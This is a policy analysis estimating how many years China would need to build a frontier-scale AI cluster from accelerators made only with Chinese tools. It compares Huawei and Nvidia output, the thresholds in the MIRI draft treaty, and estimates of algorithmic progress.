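# How many years China would need to build a frontier-scale AI cluster from chips made only with Chinese tools

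## What would be accumulated, and the limits it is measured against

Developers train the most capable AI systems on accelerators, which are chip packages built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. The leading companies use hundreds of thousands of them. Accelerators are expensive and few factories can make them, so many proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI target the hardware. A large cluster also needs a building and a power supply, whereas anyone can copy software in seconds.

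Export controls bar sales to China of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Chinese companies are building their own chipmaking tools. If an accelerator could be made entirely with Chinese tools, no foreign supplier would have a record of it, and monitoring under a treaty that relied on such records might miss the accumulating chips. How many years China would need to build a frontier-scale cluster this way depends on the flow (the computing power that factories add each year) and the stock (the computing power already in hand). It also depends heavily on the size of the target. The lowest threshold in the strictest treaty draft is 16 chips, while the largest data centre in the world now holds the equivalent of about 1.5 million.

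### Accelerators, H100-equivalents and FLOP

An accelerator has two main parts. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies, supplies data fast enough to keep them running. One factory makes the logic, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A shortage at any stage delays the finished accelerator.

Accelerators differ so much in speed that a count of chips means little, so analysts convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Based on the figures in Epoch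 AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an Amazon Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100e and an Nvidia GB200 is about 2.5.

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to multiply. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or half as many 16-bit ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit by the 16-bit rate, 990 trillion operations a second, which rounds to 10^15. The paper is a detailed draft treaty on AI published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Both definitions describe the same chip, but their operation counts differ by a factor of two, which anyone converting chips into training time has to account for.

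The H100e measures a chip's speed on paper and leaves out memory and software. A chip with fast logic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, and one without mature programming tools may never come near its rated speed. Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times, so the average H100e had become about 1.8 times as useful for that job. Scher and colleagues accept that memory and other properties matter, but less than raw operations per second. The H100e is probably good enough for drawing a legal line, but it is less suited to comparing Chinese and American chip stocks, because a Chinese accelerator with weaker memory and younger software would do less work than its rating suggests.

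Networking is also missing. Training splits one job across many chips, which must constantly exchange results. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. A million H100e spread across a thousand poorly connected rooms could answer many queries but could not train one large model in the usual way.

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. The sum has four factors:

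total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches after time lost to waiting and breakdowns. Scher and colleagues consider 16 H100s training in 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation, a rate they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, so at half that speed the 16 chips together perform about 1.6 × 10^16 a second, or 1.4 × 10^21 a day. At that pace the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Training in 16-bit numbers doubles both times.

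### The limits in the treaty drafts

Those two totals are the main thresholds in the MIRI draft. Developers could train models below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total, then get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before starting. Training above 10^24 would be illegal. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would be banned above 10^23 FLOP, a limit Scher and colleagues aim mainly at models that predate the agreement. They counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with published weights that no government could recall. A treaty could still ban large-scale post-training of those models.

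Parties would count either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by switching number formats.

The limits are set below the size of training runs that companies were already doing, on the reasoning that better algorithms will make smaller runs dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

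Since nobody can see a training run from outside, the draft also limits hardware. Any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing power would count as a covered cluster and would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Chips belong to one set if they share a location, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 or a single GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that comes to about 180 H100e. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

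Someone with 16 unregistered H100s would have to run them continuously for two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP training limit, which Scher and colleagues consider sufficiently impractical. But a hidden cluster of the same size could break the post-training ban much sooner, passing 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

The draft treaty's Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, while allowing for replacements and modest growth. The cap is meant to keep any country from building up factories that would let it race ahead after leaving the treaty.

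An earlier draft treaty set its moratorium at the same 10^24 FLOP and began regulation at 10^21, though it counted 32-bit operations and relied on states to report their own large concentrations of hardware. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risks from AI, has proposed that a network of national AI safety institutes audit models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security. The institutes could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. Enforcing any of these schemes against an undeclared Chinese project would require knowing where the chips are, so the differences between them matter less in that case than they might appear to.

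### Made in China, and made on Chinese tools

The MIRI draft addresses that problem partly by controlling chip production. Parties would monitor the factories that make logic chips and HBM, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Washington and Beijing would both have to consent to any sale or transfer of chipmaking equipment, even within one country.

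Scher and colleagues consider monitoring AI chip production feasible because a few companies dominate the industry. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic for them. Two or three companies dominate HBM, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. They acknowledge that China has an "emerging domestic supply chain" for AI chips, but still think monitoring existing production looks quite feasible.

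Made-in-China output is every accelerator that Chinese factories produce, including factories that use imported machines. All-domestic output includes only accelerators whose logic, memory and packaging are all made with Chinese-built tools. An accelerator is made in China but not all-domestic if a Chinese factory printed its logic dies on an ASML immersion DUV machine. Immersion DUV is the older type of lithography, and it can make 7-nanometre chips by exposing layers several times. An accelerator with all-Chinese logic and South Korean memory is not all-domestic either.

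An accelerator needs all three stages, so the stage with the least capacity limits total output. Suppose Chinese-built tools could make enough logic for 500,000 accelerators a year, enough packaging for 400,000, and enough HBM for 50,000. All-domestic output would be 50,000. An estimate of Chinese accelerator production that doesn't separate Chinese tools from foreign ones is therefore only an upper bound on all-domestic output, which may be much lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips that Chinese customers own, but ownership doesn't show where a chip came from.

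The distinction between imported and domestic tools matters to a treaty because foreign manufacturers know how many machines they have shipped to China and often where those machines are. Inspectors who have that number can compare it with the machines they find in declared factories. If every machine is accounted for, there is little chance of a secret production line. Inspectors have no such independent count when a country builds its own lithography machines. Only the toolmaker, its customers and the government know how many exist, and if the government is running the secret project, all of them have reason not to disclose the number.

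On paper, the MIRI draft covers such a production line. It lists lithography, deposition, etching, measurement and packaging machines as controlled equipment, and one stated aim of its production rules is to keep anyone from establishing an unmonitored supply chain. A Chinese toolmaker that secretly equipped an undeclared factory would be in breach from the first delivery. But inspectors would have no independent count to check the declarations against.

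Chips could also be secretly diverted from a known factory. Inspectors can count the silicon wafers that go in, but it is harder for them to know the yield, the share of dies on each wafer that work. If a plant reported a yield of 30 percent when the true figure was 40 percent, a quarter of its working dies would go unrecorded. This is possible with imported tools too, but if the industry used only Chinese tools and no foreign engineers came to service them, outsiders would have fewer ways to estimate the true yield. They could still use satellites, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and a chip industry large enough to matter is hard to hide altogether.

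### What the two governments have agreed

None of these limits is in force. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives a matching American account and adds that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

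In a November speech, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The article also reports that Donald Trump, when he agreed to the alert channel, said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen that month, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge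 of military AI*, 2026).

None of these announcements provides for counting chips, registering clusters or inspecting factories. MIRI's sketch of a path to a treaty places secure channels between officials at an early stage, before the two countries begin to negotiate limits on training. The two countries currently have no agreement on computing power, so a Chinese build-up using Chinese tools would not break one.

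### The largest clusters and stocks

The other end of the scale is the computing power that leading companies already have. Epoch AI lists the largest AI data centres, using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. In late 2026 the largest on the list is Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, with 1.475 million H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.019 million, and the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic has 818,000. These numbers change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, reported 946 megawatts of power for Colossus 2's computing hardware. The list now gives 1,246, so the site has apparently grown by about a third within weeks.

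The capacity of the largest AI site has doubled roughly every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects no site meaningfully bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then sites of more than 3 million H100e around the turn of 2028. It thinks its estimates for record-holding sites are within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The largest Chinese site in its data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, reached about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. The data are skewed towards the United States, so a larger Chinese site may exist.

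Epoch AI warns that the owner of a data centre may split it among several jobs or customers, and that developers can in principle link several campuses into one cluster, though so far they have done so only below frontier scale. The figure of 1.475 million is therefore best read as the most that a single site could currently use for one training run.

The latest estimates for whole companies are a year old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, with a much wider interval, and Anthropic had 1.19 million. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in each of the two previous years, and the company has committed about 50 billion dollars to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Extrapolating from another tripling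 or quadrupling, OpenAI would have between 5 and 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, though chip prices or delays could make the actual total higher or lower.

OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 for research and training and half to serve its users. An undeclared state project would have no customers to serve, so it could use all its computing for research. By Epoch AI's central estimate, a hidden stock of 1 million H100e used this way would have exceeded what OpenAI had available for research at the end of 2025.

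### Five yardsticks

"Frontier scale" can mean anything from the smallest cluster a strict treaty would cover to one large enough for a hidden project to compete with the leading companies. The table lists five sizes across this range. Its training times assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, as in the MIRI draft. Its power figures use Epoch AI's value of about 1.45 kilowatts per H100, including the chip's share of the server and other equipment. Newer Nvidia chips need less power per H100e.

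| Size in H100e | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Power, if built from H100s | Counterpart in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 23 kilowatts | The MIRI draft's registration line; the cluster of a well-funded university lab |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1.5 megawatts | Five or six racks of current Nvidia hardware |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 145 megawatts | The largest AI data centre of September 2024 |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 1.5 gigawatts | OpenAI's Abilene site in late 2026 |
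| 10 million | Under 2 minutes | 14.5 gigawatts | Half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide through 2025 |

Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A thousand would have cost some 30 million at the same price, which is a small sum for a state. A cluster of that size could pass the draft's absolute limit in under two weeks. In three months it could perform nearly 8 × 10^24 operations, more than were used to train DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear whether one with 1,000 would be found.

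A cluster of 100,000 H100e would match Colossus 1 when it opened in September 2024, and would come close to the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has found. A cluster of that size was at the frontier two years ago, but is less than a tenth of the frontier today. One million H100e is the present frontier for a single site, and a little over half of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

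Ten million H100e is more than any single site now planned would hold. Central estimates for the five largest American developers in December 2025 add up to about 6 million. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of those chips in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and at that rate would ship 10 million in five quarters. Whether a hidden stock of 10 million, or even 1 million, would give its owner a lead depends on how much computing power everyone else has kept running.

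Accumulating the chips could take anywhere from hours to a century, depending on the limit used. Suppose a covert project received 100,000 H100e a year, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, with no growth in supply and no failures. It would pass 16 H100e within two hours and 1,000 within four days. It would need a year to reach 100,000, ten years to reach a million and a century to reach 10 million. Growth in supply would greatly shorten the waits for a million and 10 million, and chip failures would lengthen them, but neither would much affect the time to reach 16 or 1,000. For those two limits, nearly all the time would go into getting Chinese-built tools to produce working accelerators.

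## The case that domestic output would stay marginal

American analysts of export controls usually judge Chinese chipmaking by comparing its output with that of American companies. By their count, China produces a few percent as many AI chips as the United States each year, and that percentage is flat or falling. Chips made only with Chinese tools would be an even smaller share. Someone who accepts those numbers can reasonably conclude that an all-domestic industry would pose little threat to a treaty, because it would fill only one data centre for every hundred filled elsewhere.

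The conclusion depends on the idea that AI rewards scale. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, written testimony for a US Senate committee, expects computing power to be the decisive factor between the two countries, because whoever has more can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more systems. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that if AI systems speed up AI research, the computing power available to run them may determine who stays ahead. On this reasoning, the absolute size of a Chinese cluster matters little compared with its size relative to the frontier. A cluster of a million H100e, which is the frontier today, would be a third of the frontier or less by early 2028.

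Feith and IFP were arguing about which chips the United States should sell to China. They assumed a race in which both sides keep building, and that assumption would not hold under a treaty.

### Huawei against Nvidia

The most detailed numbers come from Epoch AI, which in 2026 compared Nvidia with Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The Ascend chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, which puts Huawei's at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The share could be as high as 6 percent within Epoch AI's confidence intervals. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's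 shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter alone were more than twice Huawei's total for the year.

The 4 percent includes chips with foreign memory. If Huawei could use only HBM made in China, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times Huawei's. To estimate this, Epoch AI starts from forecasts of how many wafers Chinese memory makers will devote to HBM, assigns Huawei 65 to 75 percent of the largest maker's output, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. It assumes that memory runs out before logic or packaging. If either of those runs out first, the 1 percent is an upper bound.

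Huawei's immature software probably widens the gap in practice. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei has also put off selling AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

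### Memory supply and compute per chip

Epoch AI splits the gap on Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in computing power = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its total computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the HBM ratio to fall to 11 and the ratio of computing power per gigabyte to rise to 9, which would leave a gap of about 100 times.

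The first factor falls because Chinese memory makers are adding HBM capacity quickly and should waste less of it as they gain experience. The second rises for several reasons. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's logic, cannot buy EUV machines, and its best process in mass production has about half the transistor density of the one Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Nvidia's supplier TSMC is also moving to larger packages that hold more silicon. Huawei can enlarge its packages too, but bigger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a failed package wastes everything inside it. Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking logic dies, but does not expect to do so in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser dies in 2028.

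Part of the second factor depends on a choice Nvidia has yet to make. HBM is scarce for everyone, and Nvidia is considering much less memory for its 2028 flagship than it first planned. Epoch AI's central estimate is 256 gigabytes a chip, compared with one terabyte in early reports. Less memory on each chip means more computing power per gigabyte, so some of the predicted rise from 2.7 to 9 would come from Nvidia spreading its memory supply over more chips. Huawei could do the same, but it would need more logic from SMIC for every accelerator, which might make logic the bottleneck.

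The gap is also smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. Huawei would ship 1.4 percent as much total memory bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2 percent as much in 2028.

Epoch AI calculated these factors before Huawei sped up its plans in September. Two new chips, the Ascend 960DT and 960PR, are now due in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei now aims for a sevenfold performance gain over two generations, up from the fourfold gain its earlier roadmap implied. Much of the additional gain comes from handling shorter number formats, so the second factor may rise less than Epoch AI calculated for work that uses them. Somala and Bye (2026) account for the new plans in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*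 and still expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also keeps the forecast of roughly 1 percent by 2028 after the update.

### Other estimates, and why they differ

Two American think tanks used different methods in late 2025 and reached similar estimates of Huawei's AI chip output as a share of American output. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts the share at 1 to 4 percent in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. IFP converted other analysts' estimates of Ascend production into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a more powerful chip than the H100, and compared them with the output of all American designers, including Google and Amazon. To estimate the American total, it calculated Nvidia's production from its revenue and scaled that up using Nvidia's 63 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging.

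In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire multiplied the performance figures in Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps by assumed numbers of chips. In the median case, Huawei produces under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027. In the high case, which McGuire calls very aggressive, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but produces only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in the first year, 4 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. Even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

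| Estimate | Chinese output counted | Compared with | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei, including chips with stockpiled and smuggled HBM | Nvidia | Under 4%, at most 6% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM | Huawei, using only HBM made in China | Nvidia | About 0.5% |
| IFP | Huawei, all sources | All American designers | 1–2% |
| McGuire, high case | Huawei, 2 million chips | Nvidia | 4% |

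Much of the disagreement comes from what each analyst compared Chinese output with. IFP's figures for 2026 put Huawei at between 1.4 and 3.7 percent of Nvidia alone, which is close to Epoch AI's result. The estimates also depend on the number format. IFP calculated in December 2025 that the United States would have 21 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China if Nvidia's newest chips ran 8-bit numbers, and 49 times as much if they ran 4-bit numbers, which Huawei's chips could not use at the time.

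Forecasts of chip output were generally too low for both countries. McGuire's high case for 2025 was double the highest public estimate but turned out to be about right. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000 chips, and the research firm IDC counted about 812,000 shipped, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IFP expected all American designers together to make 26 million H100e in 2026, and Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. Because both sides beat the forecasts, the ratio between them hardly changed, which is some reason to trust the forecast shares more than the chip counts behind them.

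Other published figures look much larger because they count chips instead of computing power. The 41 percent in The Decoder's headline is Chinese makers' share of cards sold inside China in 2025. DIGITIMES (2026) expects Chinese vendors to have about 13 percent of the world market for high-end cloud accelerators this year. Chinese chips can reach both shares and still provide only a few percent of the new computing power, because a B300 performs nearly seven times as many 4-bit operations as an Ascend 950.

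### Foreign parts and foreign machines

Huawei's share also depends heavily on foreign components. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained the dies through a shell company despite American export controls, and Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before restrictions took effect. IFP wrote in October 2025 that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found foreign parts, and that China might not yet have mass-produced any of these chips domestically.

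Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it forecasts for 2026, about 510,000 contain stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 contain HBM made in China. The remaining 750,000 are a cheaper model, the 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply. The 0.5 percent in the table excludes these. At about half an H100e each, they would add about 380,000 H100e, raising Huawei's output with Chinese memory of any kind to around 2 percent of Nvidia's output. Their low bandwidth makes them less useful for many jobs, but they would count in full under a treaty that measured compute in operations per second.

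Dependence on foreign logic dies is also declining. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei would use up its TSMC dies and that SMIC would have enough capacity to replace them. But SMIC still needs foreign machines. According to IFP, Chinese toolmakers had none of the immersion DUV market in 2025, and one analyst it cites doubts that they will win a meaningful share within ten years. China's share of world output in 2025 was therefore probably close to zero if only all-domestic chips are counted.

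### If everyone else stopped building

All these percentages depend on the rest of the world continuing to expand its output. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Chinese output has to grow that fast just to keep its share. This is why Huawei would reach only 1 percent of Nvidia's output even though Epoch AI assumes a twentyfold increase, between the end of 2025 and 2028, in the wafers that China's largest memory maker devotes to HBM.

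A treaty that capped chip production would remove that growth. If every other country stopped adding chips at the end of 2026, the frozen stock would be at least 43 million H100e, made up of the 20 million sold worldwide through 2025 and Nvidia's 23 million for this year. If China kept adding a million a year outside the treaty, roughly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2028, its new chips would equal more than a tenth of that stock after five years. If the other countries had also shut down nine-tenths of their chips, China would pass what remained in a little over four years. An industry without imported tools would take longer, but its share would rise every year in which it made more chips than it lost.

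Chinese output could also grow quickly. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 percent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation, and it also assumes access to foreign tools. But it implies that if Huawei produced 1 percent as much as Nvidia in 2028, its output could grow more than tenfold in two years, though its share would rise less if Nvidia also grew.

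Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). That share is small in a race, but the data centre is still large by the standards of the MIRI draft. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100e, which is 5,000 times the draft's registration line. On paper, at 50 percent utilisation and with 16-bit numbers, it could reach the draft's absolute training limit in about seven hours.

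People who think Chinese output would stay marginal can reply that frozen chips still exist. By Epoch AI's count, about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself. If inspectors found a secret build-up, the other countries could restart their chips and factories, so the fair comparison is with all the computing power they could bring back into use. By that standard, even the optimistic scenario leaves China far behind, since Nvidia's output, frozen at its 2028 level, would still be about seven times Huawei's in 2030. An all-domestic industry would be further behind.

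The reply is convincing for a treaty that puts chips under guard and keeps factories running at a reduced rate, which is roughly what the MIRI draft proposes. It is much weaker if members destroy their chips or let their factories close, because rebuilding them could take years. In either case, the other countries would have to discover the project before it had trained something they could not quickly match. Until then they would have kept their own training runs below 10^24 FLOP, so their larger stock of chips would not have given them better models.

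## The case that it would reach a dangerous scale quickly

The MIRI draft treaty would ban training runs above a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, however many chips Nvidia sold, so an industry making 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or even 0.1 percent, could still equip a cluster able to break the ban. People who worry about an all-domestic Chinese supply therefore care much more about the absolute size of a hidden stock of chips than about its share of world output. They add that the stock a dangerous project needs gets smaller every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

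### How long each limit takes to reach

At 50 percent utilisation and in 16-bit numbers, an H100e performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so the time to reach a limit is:

seconds = FLOP limit ÷ (number of H100e × 5 × 10^14)

In 16-bit training, sixteen H100e take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training, which takes half as long. The table uses the 16-bit figures.

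| Stock in H100e | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (absolute limit) | 10^26 FLOP (a recent frontier run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |
| 770 | 7 hours | 3 days | 30 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

To pass the absolute limit within a month, a project would need about 770 H100e, or some 1,500 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI forecasts that the Ascends Huawei makes this year with Chinese high-bandwidth memory will total roughly 115,000 H100e, so 770 H100e is less than three days' production. Making those chips still requires foreign lithography machines, so output from Chinese tools alone must be smaller. Even if it were a hundred times smaller, a project that took all of it would have enough chips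 in eight months.

Poor chips would not change this much. If weak memory and immature software cut utilisation to 25 percent, the project would need 1,540 H100e for the same month, which is still very few. A chip that cannot finish a training run at all is a more serious problem, as DeepSeek found when it tried to train on Ascends. A project would have to solve that problem before any of these time estimates applied.

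### Why MIRI set the limits so low

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Ideally a treaty would limit what an AI can do, but developers only learn what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a training run before it starts, and inspectors can check the total by monitoring the chips. The total also tracks cost, and a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars.

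Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, as MIRI acknowledges. Companies use scaling laws, which relate training FLOP to a model's error in predicting text, to forecast a large model's performance from small experiments. These laws don't show what a model with a given error can do. They also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving quickly.

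MIRI therefore calls its limits "a gamble", and they rest on two bets. The first is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. The second is that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods invented later. Inspectors would check any run above 10^22 FLOP against a list of approved techniques, so a developer could use new methods undetected only below that line. Neither bet covers a hidden cluster that ignores the limits, which MIRI acknowledges as a remaining problem.

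Given this ignorance, MIRI argues for stopping well short of the danger, as a driver in fog would brake on learning of a cliff somewhere ahead. It gives two further reasons for a low limit. First, it expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, and models trained with 10^24 FLOP would improve in that time. Second, it thinks frontier models may be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they cannot rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

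Critics reply that the limits are far below the size of training runs that have done no great harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the draft's absolute limit. Existing laws also set much higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and therefore suggested allowing unregistered clusters of about 64 H100s. Those would need some 50 years to match the frontier even with algorithms ten times better.

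MIRI agrees that today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. It argues that the limit must also hold for future methods, and that the treaty's technical body could raise or lower it as evidence came in. The critics have the stronger argument about present methods. If runs of 10^26 FLOP have not produced a superintelligence, a run of 10^24 with the same algorithms and data almost certainly won't. The case for the low limit, and for fearing a small hidden stock of chips, depends on how fast those algorithms and data improve.

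### The same capability from fewer operations

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. It includes better model designs and training procedures, and usually better data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that algorithmic progress has an effect like owning more chips. If algorithms improved threefold each year, 100,000 H100e would do the work of 300,000 after one year and 900,000 after two.

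The older standard estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of ability falls threefold a year. Anson Ho and colleagues derived it in 2024 from models released between 2012 and 2023, counting only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a sixfold fall each year from models' abilities, training compute and release dates. That result depends heavily on which family of models is used to relate compute to ability, and ranges from no fall to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included.

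The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on a common index of ability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold. Among Chinese models, for instance, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it. Its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about a tenth as much as Qwen2.5-72B's and under the draft's absolute limit.

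These lines rest on very few models, and one line implies a 30,000-fold fall in a year. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for the tests, or because they use more computing to answer. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic who made these objections still agreed that threefold was too low for catching up with an existing model.

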